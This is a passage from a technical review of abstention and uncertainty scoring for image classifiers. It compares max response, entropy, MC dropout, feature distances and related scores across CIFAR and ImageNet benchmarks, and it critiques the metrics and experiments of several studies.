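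Most importantly for abstention, the theorem assumes that, within each region, new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Novel classes violate this assumption. If foxes activate the same units as cats, they fall in a region with many training images and few errors, and get a low uncertainty score although the classifier mislabels every one. Using the score to detect novel classes relies on their falling in sparse regions, which the theorem does not guarantee.

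### The gap to perfect abstention

The theory so far concerns the best possible rule. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real systems fall short. They compare these systems with the perfect ranking that e-AURC also uses. For a classifier with accuracy a, this ranking gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage a, and a divided by the coverage beyond that. The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the selective accuracy achieved. In the table of ten predictions at the start, the ideal accuracy at coverage 0.8 is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and the actual accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.125. e-AURC is the average of this gap over all coverages.

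Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms:

- **Bayes noise** is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the released inputs, because the images are ambiguous.
- **Approximation error** is the additional error on those inputs because the network is not the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by releasing the wrong inputs, compared with releasing those most likely to have correct labels.
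- **Statistical error** comes from measuring the gap on a finite test set, and shrinks with the square root of its size.
- **Remaining error** covers imperfect training and differences between training and test data.

The formula for approximation error does not quite match this description. It is the difference between the probability that the label is correct and the probability of class 1, so the correct decision gets an error of 0.90 for an image that belongs to class 0 with probability 0.95. Approximation error makes sense only as the amount by which a classifier falls short of the best one.

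The sum is an upper bound and can count the same errors more than once. Suppose half of all images are easy, with a 98% chance of a correct label, half are hard, with a 70% chance, and no classifier could do better. A score that ranks at random has an accuracy of 0.84 at half coverage, so the gap is 0.16. But the sum is 0.30, with 0.16 from Bayes noise on the released inputs and 0.14 from ranking error. Starting from the best ranking that the true probabilities allow avoids this double counting. That ranking would release only the easy images and leave a gap of 0.02. The other 0.14 is due to ranking, and it is the only part that a post-hoc score on a frozen network can reduce.

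In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three networks, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, and more powerful networks had smaller gaps. On CIFAR-10 images, the gap was larger when human annotators disagreed about the label, as expected from Bayes noise, and it grew as the images became more corrupted.

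They also propose detecting ranking error without knowing the true probabilities, by training a second model to predict from the network's features whether each predicted label is wrong. If this model separates errors from correct predictions better than the existing score does, the features contain information that the score doesn't use. If no such model does better, the remaining gap probably comes from ambiguous images or from the classifier itself. In their experiments, only ensembles and networks trained with a method that revises doubtful training labels could reliably predict their own errors.

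## A controlled experiment: the same networks scored in every way

Theory cannot determine how well each score works on real photographs, so Ji and colleagues applied nine scores to the same trained networks. They measured how well each score found wrong labels on familiar classes and how well it separated familiar images from novel ones. Ji's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning and Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, contains an early version of the experiment without MC dropout or cluster distance. Ji and colleagues published the fuller version in 2022.

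### Networks, scores and tests

Ji and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. VGG16 is a plain stack of sixteen layers with weights, while ResNet50 has fifty such layers and shortcuts that carry information past some of them. They trained each network five times on each dataset, with different random seeds, and set aside 7,500 images from each training set to choose settings. Average test accuracy for VGG16 was 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-100, and for ResNet50 it was 90.8% and 72.9%, respectively.

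The scores were max response, margin, entropy, MC dropout, class distance, cluster distance and the error bound based on local density (the density bound). The experiment also included a Gaussian process fitted to the network's features and a residual flow, a separate model that estimates how densely the training images cover the space of possible images.

Ji and colleagues chose the settings for each score that had them using only familiar validation images, picking those with which the score best separated correct from wrong labels. This is a harder test than the one Lee and colleagues gave class distance, which they tuned on the novel dataset itself.

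The novel images for the CIFAR-10 networks came from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This makes four tests with errors on familiar classes and eight with novel inputs.

### What the scores detected

The table gives AUROCs for ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, followed by unweighted averages over all the tests.

| Score | Familiar-class errors (ResNet50, CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-100 inputs (same networks) | Errors, average of 4 tests | Novel inputs, average of 8 tests |
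|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | 0.895 | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.800 |
| Margin | 0.894 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.797 |
| Entropy | 0.890 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.809 |
| MC dropout | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.846 | 0.773 |
| Class distance | 0.471 | 0.468 | 0.589 | 0.620 |
| Cluster distance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.782 |
| Density bound | 0.889 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.827 |

Max response, margin and entropy were nearly equal at finding errors. On ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.005, about as much as each varied between seeds. Entropy was slightly better overall. Its AUROC was higher than that of max response in nine of the twelve tests, lower in two and equal in one.

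MC dropout had a lower AUROC than max response in all twelve tests. The difference ranged from 0.004, for ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, to 0.072, for VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

Cluster distance was better at detecting novel inputs than errors, as expected from theory. On the CIFAR-10 networks it beat entropy in all four novelty tests, but it was worse than entropy at finding errors on every network. It did poorly with novel inputs on VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.639 for CIFAR-10 inputs and 0.561 for SVHN. Ji and colleagues attribute its poor results to the finer classes of CIFAR-100, which make outliers harder to identify. This can't be the whole explanation, because cluster distance reached 0.754 and 0.810 on ResNet50 trained on the same classes. The features that VGG16 learned, or the clusters found among them, must also have mattered.

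The density bound had the best average on novel inputs and beat entropy in seven of the eight tests. Its largest lead was on ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, at 0.915 against 0.858. But it was worse than entropy at finding errors on three of the four networks. It also needs far more computation. Preparing it took about 20 minutes per network for each candidate smoothing width, and Ji and colleagues tried nine widths. Entropy needs no preparation but, unlike the bound, requires a network that outputs class probabilities.

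A model of image density can fail badly as a novelty detector, as the residual flow did. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.084 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.090 for the CIFAR-100 networks. In more than 90% of pairs of a house number and a familiar photograph, it therefore rated the house number as more typical of the training data. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC above 0.9, but a user without novel images could not have known to do so.

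Ji and colleagues summarize the results by each score's average shortfall from the best score in each test. The overall shortfalls are 0.007 for the density bound, 0.014 for entropy, 0.021 for max response, 0.022 for margin, 0.036 for cluster distance and 0.054 for MC dropout. The summary is supposed to cover every combination of network and dataset, but its figures for familiar-class errors match those for the CIFAR-10 networks alone. When the CIFAR-100 networks are included, the density bound's shortfall rises to 0.009 but is still the smallest, and cluster distance (0.053) falls behind MC dropout (0.049).

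The result also depended on which methods were compared. In the thesis, Ji reported that the density bound was the best method in all four tests where one CIFAR dataset was familiar and the other novel. When Ji and colleagues added cluster distance to the comparison, it did slightly better than the density bound in three of those tests.

### A puzzle in the accuracy-coverage area

For familiar-class errors, Ji and colleagues also report AUCEA, the area under a plot of effective accuracy against coverage. Effective accuracy is the share of released labels that are correct, or one minus selective risk. Over the full range of coverage, AUCEA should therefore be about 1 − AURC, and higher values are better. Rejecting images at random should give an AUCEA equal to the network's accuracy.

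On ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, AUCEA was 0.832 for max response, 0.848 for margin and 0.984 for entropy, although their AUROCs were almost the same. Max response scored below the 0.908 that random rejection would give. Class distance ranked errors worse than chance but had an AUCEA of 0.900.

These numbers cannot all come from complete curves. With an accuracy of 0.908 and an AUROC of 0.895, the AUCEA of a complete curve would be at least about 0.94. It would be that low only if about a tenth of the errors ranked ahead of every correct prediction and the rest ranked last.

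A likely explanation is the choice of thresholds. Ji and colleagues spread 1,000 thresholds evenly over the range of each score, computed one point of the curve at each, and measured the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If many images have a max response very close to 1, they may all fall below the first useful threshold. The curve then has no points at low coverage, and the area there may not be counted.

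Suppose a network labels 100 images and gets 90 right. For 40 of the correct ones, 1 − p₁ is spread evenly between 0.0001 and 0.0007, and for the remaining images it goes up to 0.8. The thresholds run from 0 to 0.8, so they are about 0.0008 apart. At a threshold of zero the network releases no labels, so its accuracy is undefined. At the next threshold it releases all 40 at once, so the curve starts at a coverage of 0.4. If accuracy then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.9, the measured area is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The complete area would be 0.97, because accuracy is 1 throughout the missing part, which adds 0.4.

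Suppose entropy ranks these 100 images in the same order. If one rival class has all the remaining probability, the 40 confident predictions have entropies between 0.0010 and 0.0058. With thresholds spaced about 0.002 nats apart from 0 to 2 nats, the first threshold above zero releases only about seven images. The curve therefore starts at a coverage of 0.07, and the measured area is 0.90. The two scores would have AUCEAs of 0.57 and 0.90, even though they would release the same images at every coverage.

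A smaller gap would explain the published figures. If the full area for max response was about 0.98, leaving out the first 15% of coverage, where nearly every label is correct, would reduce it to about 0.83. AUROC would hardly change, because its curve plots the share of correct labels released against the share of wrong labels released, and the missing part would contain almost no wrong labels.

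The explanation also fits the order of the three scores. When a single rival class holds all the remaining probability, the margin score is twice 1 − p₁, so it spreads confident predictions out somewhat more than max response does. Entropy spreads them out much more. On ResNet50, AUCEA was lowest for max response and highest for entropy on both datasets. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.864 for max response, 0.870 for margin and 0.916 for entropy. On VGG16 the three scores were within 0.01 of each other, which makes sense if its probabilities were less extreme.

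This is an inference, because the paper does not describe how the curve starts. If the software kept a point near zero coverage, the straight line from that point would recover most of the missing area. Rounding the largest probabilities to 1 could also be a cause, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it had only a marginal effect on convolutional networks. The public code, *Predicting Generalization and Uncertainty by Shattering a Neural Network*, by xu-ji, has a separate script for each score, so someone could retrain the networks and compute the area one image at a time, as Gogulapati does for AURC.

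Unclear coverage ranges have also been a problem outside image classification. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduces a language-model study that reported AURC without stating the coverage range. Stopping the curve at 73.7% coverage instead of 100% narrowed the advantage of the original study's preferred signal but did not reverse it.

The best-known claim from the experiment is that discarding the images with the highest bounds raises accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. This figure also relies on AUCEA. It is the difference between the accuracy of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, which was 0.704, and the same network's AUCEA with the density bound, which was 0.904. Max response, the simplest score, reached 0.899 on that network, so it gave nearly all of the gain. The gain is also an average over all coverages, including very low ones that few users would accept.

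Ji and colleagues chose the bound's settings from 99 combinations using AUCEA on validation images. If AUCEA penalizes scores that bunch together, it could have favoured settings that merely spread the scores out. The AUROC comparisons are therefore the more reliable evidence from this experiment.

### How much the design can settle

The scores shared the same networks, so differences between them cannot come from one method having a more accurate classifier, except possibly with MC dropout, which can change the predicted labels. Jaeger and colleagues recommend fixing the architecture and training in this way. The five seeds also give an idea of which differences are too large to be chance. On ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the bound beat entropy by 0.040 on CIFAR-100 inputs, and neither score's standard deviation was above 0.006.

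Tuning without novel data makes the novelty results more relevant to a user who doesn't know what unfamiliar images will arrive. But each network was tested on only two kinds of novel images, and one of them, house numbers, is very different from the photographs in either CIFAR dataset.

The novelty tests also count a familiar image as a good input even if the network mislabels it. A score that correctly flags such an image as unreliable loses AUROC, so the published figures may understate how well some scores separate novel images from correctly labelled ones. Jaeger and colleagues recommend removing mislabelled familiar images from tests with new classes. Removing them could have a large effect on CIFAR-100, where ResNet50 mislabels 27% of familiar images. If those images had scores similar to the novel ones, the AUROC of max response on CIFAR-10 inputs would rise from 0.740 to about 0.83.

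The class-distance results need the most caution. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, class distance had an AUROC of 0.462 for SVHN inputs on ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported 0.939 for a ResNet with distances at the final features. Class distance did better in Ji and colleagues' test of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC of 0.833 for SVHN was the highest of any score.

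Other researchers have obtained equally uneven results. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) tested Mahalanobis distance on a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. The distance had an average AUROC of 0.928 over the paper's sets of novel images, compared with 0.752 for max response. On ImageNet-R, used to test a change of visual style, it fell to 0.562, while max response got 0.801. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tuned the distance with adversarial images, which Ji and colleagues do not report doing.

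The ResNet50 features may be part of the problem. According to Ji's thesis, the architectures were standard except for a linear layer added to ResNet50 so that its last features would come from ReLU units. The standard deviation of class distance across seeds was about 0.1 on SVHN, which suggests an unstable calculation, perhaps because the covariance matrix was poorly estimated. Training can matter too. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) got good uncertainty estimates by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class, using a network with shortcuts and spectral normalization, a training constraint that limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs. Ji and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence against class distance in general.

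MC dropout is also hard to judge because the paper does not report the dropout rate, the number of passes, where dropout was applied, or how the passes were combined into one score. A standard ResNet50 has no dropout, so Ji and colleagues must have added it to the shared networks, trained separate networks with it, or applied it to networks trained without it. Jaeger and colleagues specify 50 passes and test three ways of summarizing them. The consistently lower AUROCs are evidence against the version of MC dropout that Ji and colleagues used, but a different dropout rate or summary might have done better.

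All the familiar images were 32 by 32 pixels, and both architectures were convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was modest, at 70% to 73%. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores would rank in the same order on larger photographs or with vision transformers, whose features and probabilities can behave differently.

### Replications and extensions

No independent group appears to have repeated the full experiment. The closest check on its error-detection results comes from Gogulapati, who compared scores on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with one seed and no novel classes. AUROC was 0.923 for both max response and entropy, and 0.822 for distance to the centre of the predicted class. This supports the full experiment's finding that softmax scores detect errors on familiar classes better than a class distance does, although the distance in Gogulapati's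 test was still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Gogulapati's distance was simpler than Mahalanobis distance because it standardized each feature and ignored correlations between them. Its class centres came from 931 correctly labelled images that had not been used for training. Combining this distance with max response and entropy through logistic regression gave an AUROC of 0.881, worse than either softmax score alone. This may be partly because logistic regression fits the probability of an error and does not directly optimize the ranking.

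Hebbalaguppe and colleagues extended the idea behind the density bound to training. They reasoned that if a network is unreliable in regions without training images, artificial images could teach it to reject inputs from those regions. They pasted together patches from images of different classes, added corruptions such as blur and noise, and trained the network to put the results in an extra "reject" class. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the area without training points that the network still treated as familiar fell from 5.65 to 0.37. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an average AUROC of 0.985 across the novel datasets. The method requires retraining the classifier, so these results do not test the bound as a post-hoc score.

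A related method compares patterns of active units, as the density bound does. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes clustering the training images by how many units differ between their patterns. It also proves that if two patterns differ in a single unit, the matrices of the corresponding linear functions differ by a matrix of rank one, so the change acts along only one direction of the input. This partly supports letting neighbouring regions share their training images, as Ji and colleagues do. However, a rank-one change can be large, so neighbouring regions may have different error rates.

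## Large benchmarks: catching errors on familiar classes

The controlled experiment used small images and only two architectures. Larger benchmarks cover hundreds of networks, photographs in a thousand classes, and images altered by noise, blur or a change of camera. In the tests below, the true class is always one the network was trained on, so a good score ranks wrong predictions as less reliable than correct ones. Few scores do this better than max response, although many networks first need their logits rescaled.

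### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues took 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections and ranked each classifier's predictions by max response. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. For comparison, they cite psychology experiments in which people's confidence in their own answers typically had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75, though on different tasks.

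The best results came from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. One reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accuracy on the most confident 80%. At the 99% setting, it would label about 470 of 1,000 photographs and get about five of them wrong. No other type of network could label more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

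The architecture alone does not explain this, because vision transformers trained with other recipes were much worse at ranking their errors. Galil and colleagues found that neither extra training data, nor the optimizer, nor the way images were altered during training explained the difference. The successful recipes all used 4,096 images per training step and the others at most 2,048, but they doubt that this is enough to explain such a large gap.

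Accuracy was not a reliable guide to ranking either. Across all 523 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03. Within single families the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some and negative in others. It was 0.84 for the 31 vision transformers from the successful recipes and −0.68 for 28 networks of a related design, XCiT.

Distillation improved AUROC more than any other training method in the comparison. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network as well as the correct labels. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether distillation was used, and the distilled network almost always had the higher AUROC. This was often true even when the teacher's own AUROC was low. The reason is unknown. Distillation happens during training, so it doesn't help someone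 who has to use an existing network.

### Temperature scaling and logit rescaling

Temperature scaling works on an existing network. It divides the logits by a constant, T, which users normally choose so that the probabilities best fit a set of labelled images. Galil and colleagues fitted T on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 45,000. AUROC usually rose when the fitted T was below 1 and tended to fall when it was above 1. A T below 1 moves the logits further apart and makes the probabilities more extreme, so the networks that benefited had been underconfident.

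Changing the softmax temperature T can change how images rank. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives image A a logit of 6 for its top class and 0 for every other class. It gives image B a logit of 9 for the top class, 8.5 for a second class and 0 for the rest. Max response is 0.29 for A and 0.58 for B, so B ranks as more reliable. A scores low because the other 999 classes each have a tiny probability, and these add up to 0.71. Setting T = 0.5 doubles the logits and reverses the order, with a max response of 0.994 for A and 0.73 for B. The new order is better if the tiny probabilities are a by-product of training, and worse if they reflect real uncertainty.

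Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested many such corrections on 84 ImageNet classifiers. Instead of fitting T to the probabilities, they chose the value that gave the best ranking of errors on the 5,000 labelled images. They also proposed a correction that adapts to each image. It subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

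confidence = (z_max − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p

where ‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + … + |v_K|^p)^(1/p). The larger p is, the more the largest logits dominate this measure. With p = 4, the confidence is 1.00 for image A and 0.86 for image B, the same order as with T = 0.5. Cattelan and Silva chose p from the whole numbers up to 10.

The table gives AUROCs for two of the networks that Galil and colleagues tested. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst ranking of all their networks, and VGG16 is an older, less accurate network.

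| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, unchanged | T fitted to probabilities | T fitted to ranking | Divided by p-norm | VGG16, unchanged | VGG16, divided by p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Margin | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.862 |
| Logit margin | 0.860 | no effect | no effect | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Largest logit | 0.635 | no effect | no effect | 0.874 | 0.788 | 0.856 |

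On EfficientNet-V2-XL, plain max response had an AUROC of 0.773, and rescaling raised the best AUROC to 0.874. Before rescaling, the network's error rate stayed above 5% at every coverage. Afterwards, it could label 55.3% of images with an error rate of 2%. Switching to the logit margin, which needs no tuning, gave most of the gain. Entropy was much worse than max response, with an AUROC of 0.689. This fits the earlier point that small probabilities on many irrelevant classes can distort an entropy ranking.

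On VGG16, by contrast, no correction gave a worthwhile improvement, and the logit margin was worse than max response. Cattelan and Silva found a clear gain over max response for 58 of the 84 networks and none for the other 26. They therefore recommend checking on labelled images whether a correction helps and keeping max response if it does not. The check needs little labelled data, since fewer than 500 images were enough to choose p almost optimally for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

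The cause appears to be underconfidence. Networks that gave many images a max response very close to 1 ranked their errors well, while rescaling improved those with more moderate probabilities. Cattelan and Silva suspect the underconfidence comes from modern training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains the network to leave some probability on every wrong class, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. They did not retrain networks with and without these techniques, so this remains a plausible guess.

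After rescaling, accuracy almost completely determined AURC across the 523 networks. Some of this correlation is automatic because AURC depends on accuracy, but accuracy also largely determined how many images a network could label at a fixed error rate. Much of the apparent difference in how well the networks' confidence scores separated correct predictions from errors therefore came from the scale of their logits. A user who can choose among networks does best to take the most accurate one and then check the scale of its logits.

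### Errors from several sources

Both ImageNet comparisons concentrated on scores computed from the logits. Jaeger and colleagues compared a wider range, including MC dropout, Mahalanobis distance and three methods that train the network to estimate its own reliability. Their six datasets were iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad categories), CAMELYON (microscope images of lymph-node tissue), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images and images of new subtypes of the familiar classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal.

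The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on ordinary test images. Lower is better. ConfidNet, one of the trained methods, uses an additional network to predict the probability of the true class. The convolutional networks were small, such as VGG13 and ResNet50.

| Score | Network | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | convolutional | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
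| Entropy | convolutional | 62.7 | 8.21 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 5.59 | 4.85 |
| Max response after MC dropout | convolutional | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | convolutional | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Max response | vision transformer | 86.1 | 1.89 | 0.09 | 14.2 | 0.95 | 4.02 |
| Max response after MC dropout | vision transformer | 113 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 13.7 | 0.86 | 3.70 |
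| Mahalanobis distance | vision transformer | 188 | 4.71 | 1.23 | 21.4 | 1.48 | 5.21 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baseline is max response, computed from either a single pass or the average of several dropout passes. Some methods did better on particular datasets. ConfidNet, for example, halved the AURC of single-pass max response on CAMELYON's tissue images but more than doubled it on iWildCam, so testing on tissue images alone would have overstated how well it works elsewhere.

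Mahalanobis distance was worse than max response on all six datasets. It was also worse on both sets of corrupted images and on all four sets with new subtypes. On the new subtypes in BREEDS, for example, AURC was 0.159 with the distance and 0.105 with max response. The results on corrupted images and new subtypes are stronger evidence against using the distance to catch errors than the results on ordinary images, because a distance might have been expected to help with unusual-looking images of familiar classes.

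The rounding problem described earlier also affects this comparison. In 32-bit arithmetic, it occurred for 82% of the vision transformer's CIFAR-10 images and 53% of its BREEDS images, so Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic. Studies that used lower precision may have underrated max response, especially on accurate vision transformers.

### Two results on Monte Carlo dropout

The results for MC dropout seem to conflict. Galil and colleagues tested it with 30 passes on eleven ImageNet networks (three MobileNet and eight VGG), and AUROC fell on all of them, by 0.007 to 0.023. But Jaeger and colleagues found that averaging 50 passes improved max response on all six datasets with the convolutional networks and on five of the six with the vision transformer.

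One reason is that Galil and colleagues compared max response from a single pass with entropy from the averaged dropout passes, so some of the loss may be due to entropy. For VGG16, they report that AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.850. Cattelan and Silva got 0.856 with single-pass entropy on what appears to be the same network, since its max response had almost exactly the same AUROC. If it is the same network, switching to entropy accounts for about 0.010 of the loss and dropout for only about 0.006.

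The two studies also used different measures. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC, which also rewards accuracy, and found that dropout had made some of their networks more accurate. Galil and colleagues used AUROC, and the accuracy of their networks hardly changed. The two results are compatible if MC dropout sometimes improves the labels without ranking their reliability any better. The controlled experiment by Ji and colleagues also suggests this, since MC dropout had a lower AUROC than max response in every test.

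Even if averaging dropout passes helps on ordinary test images, it may not help after the images change. With the vision transformer, averaging gave a worse AURC than a single pass on all six tests with corrupted images or new subtypes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AURC rose from 0.010 to 0.018. With the convolutional networks, averaging improved AURC on five of the six tests.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested the usual interpretation of the dropout scores, that mutual information should suit unfamiliar kinds of images and the average entropy of the passes should suit ordinary ones. Average entropy did generally do better on ordinary images, but mutual information did not do better on altered ones, so the two kinds of uncertainty these scores are meant to measure could not be distinguished in practice.

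### What feature distances add

A distance that ranks errors poorly by itself might still improve error detection when combined with max response. Shin and Kim tested this on five ImageNet networks, using images whose true classes were among those the networks were trained on. Seventy-five of the 77 test sets came from ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of artificial corruption at five strengths each. The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 sets for three of the networks.

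| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |

On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, nearest-neighbour distance was no better than chance and Mahalanobis distance was worse. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.807. The trust score, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the closest alternative, was the most consistent of the distance scores. This makes sense because an error on a familiar class often means that another known class fits the image better.

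The features of ViT-B/16 may still be informative despite its low results. Müller and Hein had found that Mahalanobis distance separated novel from familiar classes unusually well on a vision transformer trained with augreg, and Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16 used the same training recipe. But an image can lie close to a familiar class and still get the wrong label, so a good novelty score can be useless for finding errors.

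Shin and Kim then looked for the part of the feature information that max response lacks. They reasoned that the directions in which features vary most mainly separate the classes, which max response already reflects. Their method, called CANARY, therefore removes these directions:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly labelled training images vary most, and discard them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
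2. In the remaining dimensions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and max response to percentiles among correctly labelled validation images.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on validation images.

The weight on max response was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the distance made only a small correction. The method raised the average AUROC by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16, 0.0045 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4. Across the five networks and 77 sets, it matched or beat max response in 379 of 385 cases, and the largest loss was 0.0002. Adding the distance is therefore safe but changes little on average. The gains were larger on the natural images than on the artificial corruptions.

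The experiments also show why many distance scores look more promising alone than in combination. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the distance score's AUROC by 0.056. When Shin and Kim combined the distance score with max response, this advantage shrank to about 0.002 because max response already contained most of the same information. On ImageNet-A, however, using the predicted class still mattered after the combination.

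CANARY helped most where max response was weakest. For example, two versions of ViT-B/16 differed only in their final training. CANARY's average gain on altered images was 0.0008 for the version whose max response had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, and 0.0042 for the version with 0.865. Rescaling the logits can often repair a weak max response, but Shin and Kim's comparison includes neither temperature scaling nor division by the p-norm, so it is unclear how much CANARY would add to a properly scaled network.

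A different feature-based score did better on CIFAR-100. It measures how far an image's features are from the boundary where the predicted label would change. On corrupted images, it had an AUROC of 0.801 with a ResNet-18, compared with 0.792 for max response and 0.796 for CANARY. But on some ImageNet test sets, it was as much as 0.066 below max response. Combining a feature-based score with max response can't catch every error, because a misclassified image can have features entirely typical of the wrong class.

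### Consistency under small image changes

Another way to judge a prediction is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label unchanged and one minus the average change in max response.

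Kalita and Singh's main comparison used four convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet features, each with a new final layer trained on one of four datasets. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for max response. Consistency was worse on every combination of network and dataset, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute because each image needs seven passes. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller, with 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for max response. Temperature scaling made almost no difference in the main comparison. With more than two classes, it can change the order given by max response, although Kalita and Singh state that it cannot.

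They also explain why consistency adds so little. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits caused by altering the image. If the label changes, then the original logit margin must satisfy

logit margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of Δ. Suppose a slight blur lowers the top logit by 1, raises the runner-up by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Then ‖Δ‖ is √2, and the label can change only if the margin was at most 2. A change of label therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The margin is already available from a single pass, so consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong labels than for correct ones with the same original logits.

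On ordinary images, these measures added little to the logit margin for identifying errors. Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by logit margin and tested whether the size of the movement identified errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to chance. An extra warning would be most valuable for predictions with a max response of at least 0.90. Among these, the share of changes that left the label intact had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin.

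An exception was CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, where consistency beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The networks were badly overconfident on these images. Blurring removed some of the noise, so a label that changed after blurring had probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin.

This advantage was difficult to use in practice because a user would need labelled examples of similar noise in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with max response and the margin. Adding consistency raised the AUROC on a new kind of noise by 0.067 when the training images included other kinds of noise, but by only 0.002 when they included every type of corruption except noise.

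Consistency also helped against adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network confidently wrong. In a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, consistency ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for max response. An attacker who knew about the check could usually make adversarial images score as consistent, but few of those images still fooled the classifier. Kalita and Singh tried only one such attack and do not claim that the check is secure.

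Averaging the probabilities over altered copies of an image worked better than counting changed labels. On the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC to 0.939, from 0.920 for ordinary max response. On another group of 13 networks, the AUROC was 0.865 either way. As with MC dropout, running several passes seems more useful for improving the average prediction than for measuring disagreement.

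### From a benchmark to a working system

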